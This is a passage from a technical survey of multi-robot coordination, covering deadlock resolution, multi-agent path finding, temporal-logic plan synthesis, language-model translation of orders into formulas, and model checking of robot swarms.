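The number of ways to get stuck grows quickly with the size of the team. Grover and colleagues count the possible patterns of which pairs of robots are at the safety distance. Two robots have one pattern. Three have four, because either all three are at the safety distance from one another or one stands between the other two. Four have 18. For N ≥ 3 robots, there are at least ½(N + 1)(N − 1)! patterns. This lower bound is nearly two million for a team of ten, too many for anyone to design a separate way out of each.

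### Remedies that act when robots meet

The simplest remedy is a small random velocity that gets stalled robots moving. Wang and colleagues added such perturbations to their controllers. The method needs no messages and works for teams of any size, but Grover and colleagues point out that it comes with no guarantee. The filter that caused the deadlock resumes afterward and may cause it again, and the perturbation can violate the safety constraint. Traffic rules, such as always passing on the right, are more predictable. Chandra, Zinage and colleagues (2023) report in *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* that some of these rules have formal guarantees, but that many do not extend beyond three robots.

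Grover and colleagues use a fixed maneuver instead. When two robots have almost stopped before reaching their goals, they rotate around their midpoint, staying exactly the safety distance apart, until they have swapped places. They then use their nominal controllers without a filter. The proof shows that the distance between them never shrinks after the swap, so they can't deadlock again, and both reach their goals. It assumes that the goals are farther apart than the safety distance. For three robots, the maneuver handles only deadlocks in which they form a triangle with every pair at the safety distance, the only pattern that occurred in their simulations and experiments.

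Turning works because both robots can do the same thing. At a doorway one has to go first, so something must distinguish two robots that are otherwise alike. Chandra and colleagues distinguish them by speed and leave their paths unchanged. Suppose two robots of length l approach a crossing at nearly the same speed, each at distance d from it. The first must travel d + l to clear the crossing in the time the second travels d, so it must move about 1 + l/d times as fast. For robots 1 meter long, this factor is 1.25 if they adjust 4 meters before the crossing and 2 if they wait until the last meter. If their speeds are identical to numerical precision, a central auction decides who goes first, so the method is not decentralized in that case. Chandra and colleagues expect to need the auction rarely.

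*LIVEPOINT* (Chen and Chandra, 2025) applies the idea to robots that perceive their surroundings as a cloud of points, as a laser scanner does. When the directions of two robots' relative position and relative velocity are within 0.3 radians of each other, the method makes the smallest speed change that leaves one robot at least twice as fast as the other. Chen and Chandra prove that such a change always exists and that it is unique if the speeds differ. If the speeds are equal, either robot could slow down, and the theorem does not determine which. These results do not prove that the robots reach their destinations.

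In simulation, two quadrotors with the speed changes got through a doorway and an intersection in all 50 runs of each. Without the speed changes, they collided in every run, although the barrier filter was still active and should have prevented collisions on its own. In this comparison, the speed changes therefore prevented collisions rather than deadlocks. Each method had the same outcome in all 50 runs of a given scenario, which suggests that the runs differed little.

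### The yielding matrix

Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, put the asymmetry into the cost. Their robots drive along straight corridors that meet at a crossing, and a central controller sets all the accelerations. The barrier function allows only one robot in the crossing at a time. To the usual cost of departing from the nominal commands, the controller adds a second cost based on a *yielding matrix* Q. For two robots with accelerations u₁ and u₂, this cost is, apart from a constant,

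(q₁₂ + q₂₁)u₁u₂ + u_m(q₁₂ − q₂₁)(u₁ − u₂)

where u_m, a negative number, is the strongest possible braking. If q₁₂ is larger than q₂₁, the second term favors more acceleration for robot 1 than for robot 2, so robot 2 tends to yield.

Rostomyan and colleagues prove that N robots can't deadlock if two conditions hold. The nominal controllers must command every robot to accelerate when all have stopped, and some robot k must have precedence over every other robot j, meaning that q_kj is positive and larger than q_jk. To see why, suppose that all the robots have stopped and every commanded acceleration is zero. At zero speed, acceleration has no immediate effect on the barrier function, so the two costs alone determine the commands. Both favor a positive acceleration for robot k, so it starts to move, which contradicts the supposition.

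Precedence influences the order in which robots cross but doesn't determine it. In one simulation, the robot with precedence broke down 10 meters before the center of the crossing, and the other went first. "Deadlock" here means only that every robot has stopped and none has cleared the crossing, so ruling it out doesn't prove that every robot eventually gets through. If a robot breaks down inside the crossing, for example, the other stops at the edge and waits. The controller can also violate the barrier condition by a bounded amount, so designers have to enlarge the safety margin. The theorem covers N robots, but the simulations had only two.

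### An order that emerges without messages

*Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard, 2026) proves more than this for robots with no central controller. Each robot keeps an internal number z, which raises its speed when positive and lowers it when negative. The robot estimates who would reach a crossing first from the positions and velocities it observes. This estimate pushes z up if the robot would arrive earlier and down if it would arrive later. The resulting speed changes widen the difference in arrival times, which strengthens the push on z. In a mild conflict z decays back to zero, but in an urgent one the feedback outweighs the decay, and small differences caused by noise or timing grow into a definite crossing order.

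For any finite number of robots, the theorem guarantees that they always keep the required distance, settle on an order without cycles, and clear all conflicts in finite time. It assumes that every robot follows the same control law and that changing speed is enough to resolve the conflicts. It also requires paths that cross at an angle, which excludes head-on meetings. Two robots must not both be within a certain distance of the crossing point at the same time. This distance, measured along each path, is the safety distance divided by the sine of the crossing angle. With a safety distance of 1 meter, it is 1 meter for paths at right angles and 5.8 meters at ten degrees, and it grows without limit as the paths line up. Sinhmar and colleagues leave head-on meetings to a planner that finds new paths.

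### Deciding the order in advance

A planner can also decide which robot goes first before any of them moves. In *multi-agent path finding*, the planner gives each robot a timed path to its goal through a graph of connected locations, so that no two robots collide. Finding the best plan is NP-hard, as Berndt, van Duijkeren and colleagues (2020) note in *A Feedback Scheme to Reorder a Multi-Agent Execution Schedule*, so computing time can rise steeply as the team grows.

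Conflict-based search, a widely used method that Sharon and colleagues published in 2015, first plans each robot's best path as if the robot were alone. It then looks for a conflict, such as A and B entering the same square at the same time, and splits the problem into two versions. One bars A from that square at that time, and the other bars B. In each version, it replans only the robot with the new restriction. It keeps working on the version with the lowest total travel time until it finds one with no conflicts. In the corridor, this produces a plan where one robot waits in the bay while the other passes.

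Robots often run late, and a plan with exact times then fails. An *action dependency graph* keeps the order of the moves in the plan and discards the times. Each node is a move by one robot, and an arrow from one move to another means that the second may not start until the first is complete. *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) describes a system in which robots report each completed move and receive their next move only when every move that must come before it is done. If B has to wait in the bay for A, it waits however late A is.

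Berndt and colleagues prove that the robots never collide and all finish in finite time if the graph has no cycles and the robots are delayed only finitely many times, each for a finite time. Without a cycle, some unfinished move can always go ahead. A small change to existing planners prevents cycles, provided the map has more locations than robots.

The drawback is that one late robot can hold up others that are on schedule. Letting the others go first isn't always safe. *Bidirectional Temporal Plan Graph* (2024) gives an example in which changing the order at one location leaves two robots face to face, each trying to enter the other's place. Its method identifies in advance which changes of order are harmless. Berndt and colleagues instead choose the order again while the robots are running, using an optimization that allows only graphs without cycles. *Receding Horizon Re-ordering of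 Multi-Agent Execution Schedules* (2023) extends this approach and keeps the guarantee.

### What the corridor requires

Of these methods, only advance planning is certain to get A and B past each other. On a single track, they have no room to steer around each other, and changing speed would not let them pass. The yielding matrix and Sinhmar and colleagues' control law both assume that the robots' paths cross. A random push might send one robot into the bay but is not guaranteed to.

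Planning gives up decentralization and much of the robots' ability to react. The planner needs a map, every robot's goal and a working link to each robot. The graph contains only the robots' own moves, so the robots still need a safety filter to avoid people and other vehicles. If a pallet falls across the track and the filter stops A in front of it, A waits until someone clears the pallet. Until then, B stays in the bay, and any robot whose next move depends on B's must also wait.

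## Plans proved correct as they are made: temporal logic for teams

A path-finding planner sends each robot to a single goal, but most team tasks also involve repetition and order. Suppose robots A and B must both patrol the warehouse and recharge from time to time. B must also deliver a crate to a loading dock behind a closed door, which A must first open by driving to a control panel. An engineer could write a program for this and then verify it with model checking. In *formal synthesis*, the engineer instead states the task precisely, and an algorithm computes a plan that provably carries it out.

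### The task as a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) starts from *atomic propositions*, statements such as "A is at the panel" that are true or false at each step. The connectives ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ¬ (not) combine them, and temporal operators relate them to later steps. "Next φ", written X φ, holds if φ is true at the following step. "φ until ψ", written φ U ψ, holds if ψ is true now or at some later step and φ is true at every step before that. "Eventually φ", written F φ, is short for "true until φ", and "always φ", written G φ, means that ¬φ never happens. Together, GF φ means that φ keeps recurring forever.

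| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| A and B keep returning to their aisles | GF aisle_A ∧ GF aisle_B |
| Both keep recharging | GF charge_A ∧ GF charge_B |
| B stays out of the dock until A reaches the panel | ¬dock_B U panel_A |
| B eventually reaches the dock | F dock_B |

The whole task is the conjunction of the four rows. LTL specifies the order of events but not the time between them, so a plan in which A recharges once a year satisfies the task.

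### From formula to plan

The survey by Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs describes the standard synthesis procedure for one robot. The engineer first divides the floor into cells, so that the same propositions are true everywhere within a cell. The cells become the nodes of a graph, with an arrow from one cell to another if the robot can drive from the first to the second. The procedure extends directly to a team. Each node then lists the cells of all the robots, and each arrow represents a simultaneous move by all of them.

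Software then translates the formula into a *Büchi automaton*, a machine with finitely many states that reads an infinite sequence of steps and accepts it if the machine passes through a designated accepting state infinitely often. For the door and the delivery, three states are enough: waiting for A to reach the panel, waiting for B to deliver, and done. The first state has no transition for a step in which B is at the dock and A is not at the panel, so a plan that lets B in early cannot continue. For the recurring goals, the automaton waits for each of the four in turn and passes through an accepting state at the end of every round. An algorithm can translate any LTL formula this way. The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, although Tumova and colleagues note that it is usually much smaller in practice.

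The next step is to form the *product*, which pairs every joint position of the robots with every state of the automaton. A move is legal in the product only if both the robots and the automaton can make it. A path through the product therefore records where the robots are and how much of the task they have finished.

Finally, a graph search looks for a *lasso*, a path to an accepting state followed by a loop that returns to it. In the warehouse, the path would cover the door and the delivery, and the loop would take both robots through their aisles and chargers over and over. Deleting the automaton's half of each pair leaves a list of cells for each robot to visit.

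The plan is correct by construction because accepting paths in the product correspond exactly to plans that satisfy the formula. If any such plan exists, a lasso-shaped one does too, so if a search of the whole product finds no lasso, the task is provably impossible for this map and these robots. Unlike a barrier function, the proof of a plan's correctness also covers liveness, because the plan's loop keeps the robots returning to their aisles and chargers.

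All of this assumes that every move ends where the graph shows. If a move can have several outcomes, or if people in the building also act, the search becomes a game against an opponent, and the automaton usually has to be deterministic. Tumova and colleagues point out that for some formulas, the size of the deterministic automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

### From plan to motion

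Each arrow in the graph represents a claim about what the robots can physically do. In *Coupled Multi-Robot Systems under Linear Temporal Logic and Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, Lindemann, Nowak and colleagues include a transition only if some controller can drive the robot from any pose in one region to the next region in finite time. In their system, small wheeled robots called TurtleBots follow LTL plans, while standard navigation software finds waypoints between the regions and steers around whatever the robot's sensors detect. That software is not proven to get a robot through when another one stands in its way, so the finite-time assumption can fail.

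In *Automated Formation Control Synthesis from Temporal Logic Specifications*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attach a deadline to each move. Besides barrier functions for safety, their controller uses a *control Lyapunov function*, a quantity V that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. The controller must make V shrink at a rate of at least α₁V^(1+1/μ) + α₂V^(1−1/μ), where μ > 1 and α₁ and α₂ are positive. V then reaches zero within μπ/(2√(α₁α₂)), however far away the robots start. With α₁ = α₂ = 1 and μ = 2, that is 3.14 time units. But Tumova and colleagues warn that the requirement to make progress can conflict with safety. If safety takes priority, the robots may stop in the deadlock described in the previous section before they finish the plan, even if the plan is correct.

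Another assumption is that the robots all step together, as they do in the product. On a real floor, B might reach the dock while A is still driving to the panel, so the robots have to confirm their moves to each other or to a server, much as they do with an action dependency graph.

### Ten robots on a hundred cells

Each added robot multiplies the number of joint positions, so ten robots on a map of 100 cells have 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰. In *STyLuS*, Kantaros and Zavlanos (2018) tested their planner on a task whose automaton has 21 states. The product of the automaton and the joint positions has about 2 × 10²¹ states, and a computer examining a billion per second would need more than 66,000 years to check them all.

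A good planner doesn't have to visit every state. Symbolic model checkers, which represent huge sets of states by compact formulas, can solve this case in about 1.5 seconds, but they do worse on larger maps. Kantaros and Zavlanos compared two of these checkers with their own method, which samples the product instead of building it.

| Robots | Locations per robot | Product states | Sampling | Faster model checker |
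|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10²¹ | 1.1 s | 1.5 s |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10³¹ | 3.8 s | 40 s |
| 10 | 2,500 | 10³⁵ | 12 s | 31 min |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10³⁰⁰ | 37 s | failed |
| 200 | 10,000 | 10⁸⁰¹ | 35 min | failed |

The sampling method grows a tree of states from the robots' starting positions. At each step it picks a state in the tree, favoring those whose automaton state is closest to acceptance, and then picks a next location for each robot, favoring the shortest path to the location the automaton requires for that robot. Once the tree reaches an accepting state, the method grows a second tree to search for a loop back to that state. For 200 robots, the two trees together held only 728 states.

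Most of the speed comes from the bias in the sampling. Kantaros and Zavlanos (2017) introduced the approach without this bias in *Sampling-Based Optimal Control Synthesis for Multi-Robot Systems under Global Temporal Tasks*, where it handled products with billions of states. On a problem of about that size, with nine robots, the biased version found its first accepting state in 0.42 seconds, while uniform sampling took 1.34 hours.

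The method cannot prove that a task is impossible. If a plan exists, the probability of finding one approaches 1 as the number of samples grows, but when the planner has found nothing after an hour, it may need another minute or there may be no plan to find. Any plan it does find is correct, because every branch of the tree is a legal move in the product, but the plan may be longer than necessary. In the nine-robot problem, 5.5 hours of further sampling shortened the best opening path from 415 to 315 meters. It is unclear how well the run times carry over to warehouses, since all the larger maps were randomly generated graphs. Locations in the largest map had 42 neighbors on average, compared with four for a square on a warehouse floor.

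### Splitting the task, or counting heads

Much of the product is unnecessary if the robots' duties barely interact. A's and B's patrols, for example, are connected only by the door. Schillinger, Bürger and Dimarogonas developed planners that look for parts of a formula that different robots can carry out independently. If each of ten robots could search its own product of 100 cells and 21 automaton states, the total would be 21,000 states instead of 2 × 10²¹. Kantaros and Zavlanos object that this decomposition works only for missions that end, and that it doesn't guarantee the best plan. It therefore can't handle a perpetual patrol, nor can it split a task in which every part depends on every other.

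Ignoring which robot is which also reduces the planner's work. In the counting logic of Sahin, Nilsson and Ozay, a proposition can require at least *m* robots to satisfy a condition without specifying which ones. If ten robots are interchangeable, a planner has to track only how many are in each of the 100 cells. There are about 43 trillion such arrangements, compared with 10²⁰ when each robot is tracked separately. An integer program can avoid listing even these by using a variable for the number of robots in each cell.

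Chen, Wang and colleagues take the idea further in *Automatic Control Synthesis for Swarm Robots from Formation and Location-based High-level Specifications*. Their basic proposition is "at least one robot is in region r", and others describe formations, such as a diamond around a target. In one example with five regions, synthesis took 0.655 seconds and produced a plan with six states. At each step, an integer program assigns robots to regions. It minimizes the total distance they travel while keeping the number in each region between a minimum and a maximum and moving robots only between neighboring regions. Barrier functions then keep the robots apart as they drive. Chen and colleagues ran the system on 20 physical ground robots.

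The size of the swarm doesn't affect synthesis time, but it does affect whether the plan is feasible. A formation needs at least one robot for each corner of its shape, so the example, which calls for two diamonds while other robots cover a third region, needs at least nine robots. Synthesis time can grow exponentially with the number of propositions. The motion guarantee assumes that robots can move in any direction. The physical robots could not, so Chen and colleagues increased the safety distance to compensate. They also acknowledge that deadlocks can occur.

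A specification that only counts robots can't require that the robot carrying the crate be the one that enters the dock. Capability logics partly restore such distinctions by letting a task require a certain number of robots with a given skill, for example two that can lift and one with a camera. According to *Multi-Agent Planning with Spatio-Temporal and Topological Constraints using STL-GO* (Paul, Kudalkar and colleagues, 2026), planning in Capability Temporal Logic is typically an optimization over assignments and schedules. The planner must search more combinations than with identical robots, but robots with the same skills remain interchangeable.

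### Deadlines and margins

Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time intervals to the temporal operators. Its basic statements have the form μ(x) ≥ 0, where μ is a function of the continuous state x. If *d* is B's remaining distance to the dock in meters, then F₍₀,₆₀₎(1 − d ≥ 0) means that B comes within a meter of the dock at some time in the first 60 seconds. G over an interval requires a condition to hold throughout it, and φ U ψ over an interval requires ψ to hold at some time within it and φ to hold until then.

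STL also measures how well a trajectory satisfies a formula. This number, the *robustness* ρ, follows from a few rules:

- For μ(x) ≥ 0, it is the value of μ.
- Negation reverses the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two values.
- "Eventually" takes the largest value over the interval, and "always" takes the smallest.
- "φ until ψ" considers each time t′ in the interval, takes the smaller of ψ's value at t′ and φ's lowest value up to t′, and keeps the best result.

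The trajectory satisfies the formula if ρ is positive and violates it if ρ is negative. If B's closest approach is 40 centimeters, ρ is 0.6, so B could have stopped up to 60 centimeters farther away and still met the requirement. The extra expressiveness of STL makes synthesis generally undecidable, though it is decidable for LTL. In practice, planners fix a finite horizon and look for a trajectory with high robustness.

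Mixed-integer programs, which combine continuous variables with yes-or-no ones, are the classic way to do this. For "eventually μ ≥ 0", the program has a binary variable δₜ for every time step and requires at least one of them to be 1. It also requires ρ ≤ μ(x(t)) + M(1 − δₜ), where M is a very large number. This constraint keeps ρ from exceeding μ at any time step where δₜ is 1, and has no effect where δₜ is 0. So the solver can get a positive ρ only by finding a time when the robot meets the condition. With linear motion and linear or convex conditions, solvers find the best plan on the chosen time grid, but the computation grows quickly. A 60-second deadline needs 61 binary variables at one-second steps and 601 at tenth-second steps.

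Keeping robots apart adds still more variables. Eappen, Xiong and colleagues (2026) note in *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* that if each robot's path has K segments, the number of extra variables grows with the number of pairs of robots times K². With 20 segments, that is on the order of 18,000 for ten robots and 200,000 for 32. They cite earlier tests in which such a program ran out of time on simple tasks with only five robots.

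### Formulas about who can reach whom

Some team requirements concern the links between robots. For example, B might always need a radio link to at least one robot that isn't charging. STL-GO, an extension of STL with graph operators, can express this directly. It treats sensing, communication and task assignment as separate graphs that change as the robots move. Its operators count a robot's incoming or outgoing links with neighbors that meet some condition, and require the count to lie in a given range. They can also restrict the links by distance or signal quality, and require the count to hold in at least one of several graphs or in all.

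Paul and colleagues built the first planners for this logic and tested them on a simulated search-and-rescue mission. Locator drones had to find emergencies, report them and assign rescuer drones within time limits. The locations of the emergencies weren't known in advance, so the planners covered every combination of emergencies at two or three possible sites. The drones followed a common plan until an observation distinguished one case from another. The number of cases doubles with each added site, so ten sites would give 1,024.

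Paul and colleagues compared a mixed-integer program with a *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solver, which looks for any values that make a logical combination of linear inequalities true. For nine locators, three rescuers and all three graphs, the mixed-integer program took 1,480 seconds in total and the SMT solver took 16.5. The SMT solver accepts any valid plan, however roundabout. When they used the mixed-integer program to look for short rescue routes, it reached its time limit, even for the smallest teams with no graph operators.

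Paul and colleagues prove that any solution either solver returns satisfies the formula. The theorem assumes that one planner controls all the robots, that their motion is linear and exactly known, and that the surroundings change as predicted within each case. The drones execute each branch without correcting for errors along the way.

### How far deadlines scale

Recent planners handle larger teams by giving up part of the exact search. *Multi-Agent Temporal Logic Planning via Penalty Functions and Block-Coordinate Optimization* (Vlahakis, Bahari Kordabad and colleagues, 2026) replaces the constraints with penalties and improves one robot's trajectory at a time, while an outer loop keeps raising the penalty for violations. Each update is small, but gradient methods on problems like this can settle on a plan that is only locally best or that still violates the formula. *Scalable Multi-Robot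 Task Allocation and Coordination under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) separates the allocation and coordination of tasks from motion planning and control, so that each robot can plan its own movements. The schedule holds only if the robots can drive at the speeds used to compute it.

*UMBRELLA* (2026) plans for mixed teams of drones and ground robots that track and intercept moving targets. In a comparison on one scene, the longer of its two reported planning times was 4.7 seconds, while a mixed-integer program took 905.6 seconds.

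Eappen and colleagues report the strongest combination of speed and team size, planning for 32 robots in about a second. They first train a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic data step by step, on the trajectories of a single robot. To plan for a team, the model starts with one noisy trajectory per robot and gradually removes the noise. At each step, the method nudges all the trajectories toward higher STL robustness and toward paths that simulated robots can follow without colliding. An earlier learned planner took less than a tenth of a second, but it gave every robot the same task and needed hours of retraining for a new task. It also tended to give all the robots similar plans, which bunched them together and led to deadlocks and collisions, whereas the diffusion model produces more varied plans.

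The planner is fast, but there is no proof that it will find a satisfying plan. This problem is limited because a computer can calculate a finished plan's robustness in moments and reject the plan if the value is negative. A more serious limitation is that each robot has to pass through its planned states in order but may do so at its own pace, so a deadline of ten steps counts steps of the plan rather than seconds. Each formula also covers only one robot's trajectory, so it can't require B to wait for A to open the door. Eappen and colleagues left obstacles out of their scaling tests because the learned safety controller is known to deadlock around them.

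### A deadline as a feedback law

All these planners compute a trajectory in advance. Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2021), in *Barrier Function-based Collaborative Control of Multiple Robots under Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, turn the deadline into a rule that tells each robot how to move from wherever it happens to be. They use a barrier function that changes over time. The simplest form is

b(x, t) = γ(t) + μ(x)

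where μ is the function from the STL formula and γ is a schedule that the designer chooses. For an "eventually" task, γ must have fallen to zero or below at some time in the interval. If b is still at least zero at that time, μ must be too, and the robots have met the deadline. For an "always" task, γ must be at or below zero throughout the interval.

Suppose B is 31 meters from the dock and has 60 seconds to come within 1 meter. Then μ = 1 − d starts at −30, and a suitable schedule is γ(t) = 30 − t/2. The condition b ≥ 0 becomes d ≤ 31 − t/2, so B must stay inside a zone around the dock whose radius shrinks by half a meter per second. With α(b) = b, the barrier condition requires B to approach at a speed of at least 0.5 − b meters per second.

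When B is on schedule, b is zero and B must approach at 0.5 meters per second or more. When B is 5 meters ahead, it may stop or back away to let another robot pass. If someone pushes it 1 meter behind schedule, it must at first approach at 1.5 meters per second or more, and this minimum falls toward 0.5 as it catches up. A fixed timetable doesn't correct for such delays. If the deadline were 10 seconds, though, B would need to average 3 meters per second, and its top speed is 2. The theory places no limit on the commands, so the designer must check separately that the motors can carry them out.

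To combine several tasks, Lindemann and Dimarogonas merge their functions into one:

b = −(1/η) ln Σ exp(−ηbₗ)

The function b is smooth and never exceeds the smallest bₗ, so keeping b at or above zero keeps every bₗ at or above zero. When a task's interval ends, the controller removes that task's term from the sum. This can only raise b, so the switch never puts the robots in violation.

Each robot in a team takes a share of the barrier condition, as in Wang and colleagues' collision filter. Sharing is harder here because b falls as time passes even if no robot moves. A robot whose motion has no effect on b at some moment can't contribute its share, so an equal split may have no solution. Under Lindemann and Dimarogonas's decentralized condition, the robots' commands can jump, and their proof uses a theory of differential equations that allows for this. Robots that share a task must be able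 to communicate, and each robot may belong to only one such group. Each robot must also be able to move in every direction its state describes, which excludes cars and most wheeled robots. The guarantee holds despite unknown disturbances, as long as they stay below a known bound.

The method covers only a fragment of STL. Inside a temporal operator, a formula may contain conditions on the state, their negations, and combinations of these joined by "and". The operators "always", "eventually" and "until" must have finite intervals. They may be joined by "and", but not by "or", and they may not be nested. This excludes "Recharge within every 20-minute period, forever", though an engineer can still cover one shift by listing its periods separately. Tumova and colleagues describe later work that extends the fragment, including to some formulas with "or".

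Lindemann, Nowak and colleagues found another way to get repetition. They combine robots with LTL tasks and robots with STL tasks, and use a related feedback method for the STL robots. An STL robot that has to stay close to an LTL robot on an endless patrol ends up patrolling too. They recommend STL where timing or coordination between robots matters, and LTL elsewhere.

### When a robot fails

If A breaks down after opening the door, it can't carry out the rest of its plan. The planner still has the other robots' positions and the current state of the automaton, so it can remove A from the model and search for a new lasso from there. The new plan is as correct as the old one, and the team doesn't have to repeat finished work. But the original formula requires A by name to keep patrolling, and no plan without A can satisfy that, so someone has to change the formula before the planner can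 find a new plan.

Counting formulas tolerate robot failures better. In Chen and colleagues' swarm, a requirement for "at least one robot" holds whichever robot fulfills it, and the number of robots can change during the mission. If one drops out, the integer program can assign another, provided enough remain. Planning speed also matters more after a failure than before a mission. A team of 200 may be able to wait 35 minutes for its first plan, but not for a new one while a broken robot is blocking an aisle. *UMBRELLA* includes a test in which a ground robot fails 40 seconds into the mission and a drone fails 30 seconds later.

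Sometimes the remaining robots can't complete everything on time. Lindemann and colleagues describe a controller for conflicting STL tasks that relaxes its requirements in stages. It first loosens the schedule but still requires each robot to satisfy its formula. If that doesn't help and there is enough time, the robots involved postpone their own tasks and complete the one at risk together. As a last resort, the controller allows negative robustness, in small steps that keep the violation as small as it can. The guarantee then covers only how far the robots fall short of completing the task.

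### From plain language to formulas

Few warehouse managers write temporal logic, so some tools translate English into it. Older tools accept only a restricted form of English in which every permitted sentence has a fixed translation. Tumova and colleagues report growing interest in using large language models to translate ordinary sentences into LTL or STL, and cite work that provides guarantees about the translation.

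These guarantees can come from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns a model's uncertain answers into sets with a known error rate. Engineers collect *n* sample orders with their correct formulas and score how poorly the model rates each correct formula. To allow an error rate of α, they set a threshold at the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest. For a new order, the system keeps every candidate formula that scores at or below the threshold. If the new order comes from the same source as the samples, this set contains the correct formula with probability at least 1 − α. If the set contains exactly one formula, the robots can use it. Otherwise, the system asks a person.

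In 2024, Wang, He and Kantaros applied conformal prediction to robot teams in a planner called S-ATLAS, where language models choose the robots' actions without an intermediate formula. A robot acts on its own when the model is confident enough and asks for help when it is not. The team can then reach a success rate set by the user, assuming the robots carry out each chosen action successfully.

A statistical guarantee of this kind is much weaker than the proof that relies on it. If each translation is correct with probability 0.95 and errors are independent, the chance that ten orders are all translated correctly is about 60 percent. The rate is an average over orders like those in the sample, and an unusual order during an emergency may not resemble any of them. The synthesis step can't correct a mistranslation. If a model translates "keep patrolling" as F aisle_A instead of GF aisle_A,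 the planner produces a plan that provably satisfies the formula but has A visit its aisle only once.

Human authors make such mistakes too, and the formula for the door contains one. It keeps B out of the dock until A reaches the panel, but it does not require the door to stay open. If the door closes when A drives away, B's plan can satisfy every line of the specification and still send B into a closed door.

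## Checking every case: model checking and proof for teams of any size

Model checking could have caught the mistake about the door. An engineer gives software a requirement and a model of a finished design, and the software examines every state the model can reach. It either confirms that the model meets the requirement or produces a *counterexample*, a run that violates the requirement.

Suppose the door stays open only while A is at the control panel, and A sends B a message when it gets there. A is in its aisle or at the panel, B has or hasn't received the message, and B is outside or in the doorway, so the model has at most eight states. The engineer has to specify the requirement, which here is that B never enters the doorway while the door is closed. The software then searches from the starting state and finds a violation in three moves: A reaches the panel and sends the message, A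 returns to its aisle, and B drives into the doorway.

For requirements about infinite runs, the checker uses the methods of temporal logic planning. It translates the negation of the requirement into a Büchi automaton and searches the product of the automaton and the model for a lasso. A planner would use the lasso as a plan, but the checker reports it as a counterexample. If there is no lasso, every run of the model satisfies the requirement.

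### Probabilities for a foraging swarm

A yes-or-no answer gives little information about designs that depend on chance. A probabilistic model checker assigns a probability to each move and calculates how likely a requirement is to hold by solving equations instead of averaging over many simulated runs.

Konur, Dixon and Fisher (2010), in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, applied the method to robots that search an arena for food and carry it to a nest. Each robot is always in one of five states: searching, grabbing an item, depositing it, heading home without food, or resting. At each step, a robot that is trying to grab an item succeeds with probability 0.8, loses the item with probability 0.1, and otherwise tries again. The chance p that it gets the item before losing it therefore satisfies p = 0.8 + 0.1p, so p is 8/9. (This ignores a time limit of 50 steps, which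 almost never matters.)

PRISM, the model checker they used, could handle about 10¹⁰ states. Fifteen robots with five states each have three times that many joint states, even without counting the timers that record how long each robot has been searching or resting. More detailed models reach the limit with fewer robots. According to *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022), researchers who modeled each robot's controller almost as engineers had implemented it could check only swarms of fewer than four robots.

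Konur and colleagues therefore kept a single copy of the five-state machine, with a counter for the number of robots in each state. If 20 robots are searching and each has a 0.3 chance of finding food, the equations move six of them to grabbing, rounding any fraction to the nearest whole robot. Without timers, 100 robots can spread over five states in about 4.6 million ways, compared with roughly 10⁷⁰ when the model tracks each robot separately.

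In their model, each step of searching or grabbing costs a robot 50 units of energy, each delivered item brings in 250, and the swarm starts with 2 million. PRISM gave these results:

| Requirement | Swarm sizes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| From second 2,000 to second 10,000, energy never falls below its starting level | 100–500 | 0.59 |
| As food becomes scarcer, energy never falls below 1.9 million | 100–500 | 1 |
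| As food becomes scarcer, energy exceeds 3 million at some time and is above it at the end | 100–500 | 0.31 |
| After second 2,000, at least 10 robots are always searching | 100–200 | 0.99 |

The value of 0.59 appears to be the share of settings in which the swarm keeps its energy up, not the chance that a particular swarm does. The calculation covers every swarm size in the range and every probability of finding food from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01. Given those two numbers, the equations determine how the counters change. For an operator who knows roughly how much food there is, the simulations of 100 robots are more useful, because they show that the swarm lost energy when the probability of finding food was below 0.5 and gained energy when it was above 0.5.

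The counters also don't record positions, so the model can't represent two robots colliding or searching the same corner. Konur and colleagues omitted the collision avoidance that was part of the original robot design. The equations also replace random variation with averages, so they can't show how often a swarm does badly by chance.

### When a few robots stand for all teams

Checking a design for teams of 100 to 500 robots doesn't show that it works for 501. Apt and Kozen proved in 1986 that no algorithm can decide, for every design, whether a property holds for teams of all sizes. A line of *n* robots that pass messages can act as a computer with *n* cells of memory, so an algorithm that answered the question for all *n* could determine whether an arbitrary program ever halts, which is impossible.

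For some designs, though, there is a *cutoff*, a team size beyond which adding robots doesn't change whether a requirement holds. Suppose a charging room has three chargers, and each robot drives in whenever its battery is low. The room must never hold more robots than chargers. Teams of up to three always satisfy this requirement, but a team of four can violate it. So can any larger team, since four robots can enter while the rest stay outside. The cutoff is therefore four, and checking teams of one to four shows which team sizes are safe. An engineer who stopped at three would miss the violation.

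Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, found a class of designs in which the requirement determines the cutoff. In these designs, all robots are copies of one template with finitely many states, and at each step either one robot moves alone or all the robots make the same move together. If the requirement refers to *k* robots, the cutoff is *k*. The charging-room requirement that "no four robots are ever in the room together" refers to four robots, so for a design in this class the cutoff is four.

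The proof compares a team of *k* robots with a larger one. Deleting the extra robots from any run of the larger team leaves a legal run of the other *k*, because no robot's own move depends on the others, and a move that the whole team can make together is still available to those that remain. Conversely, adding robots that copy robot 1 to any run of the smaller team gives a legal run of the larger one. The copies repeat each of robot 1's own moves immediately after it, so when the whole team has to move together, they are in the same state as robot 1 and can join in. The *k* named robots can therefore do the same things in both teams.

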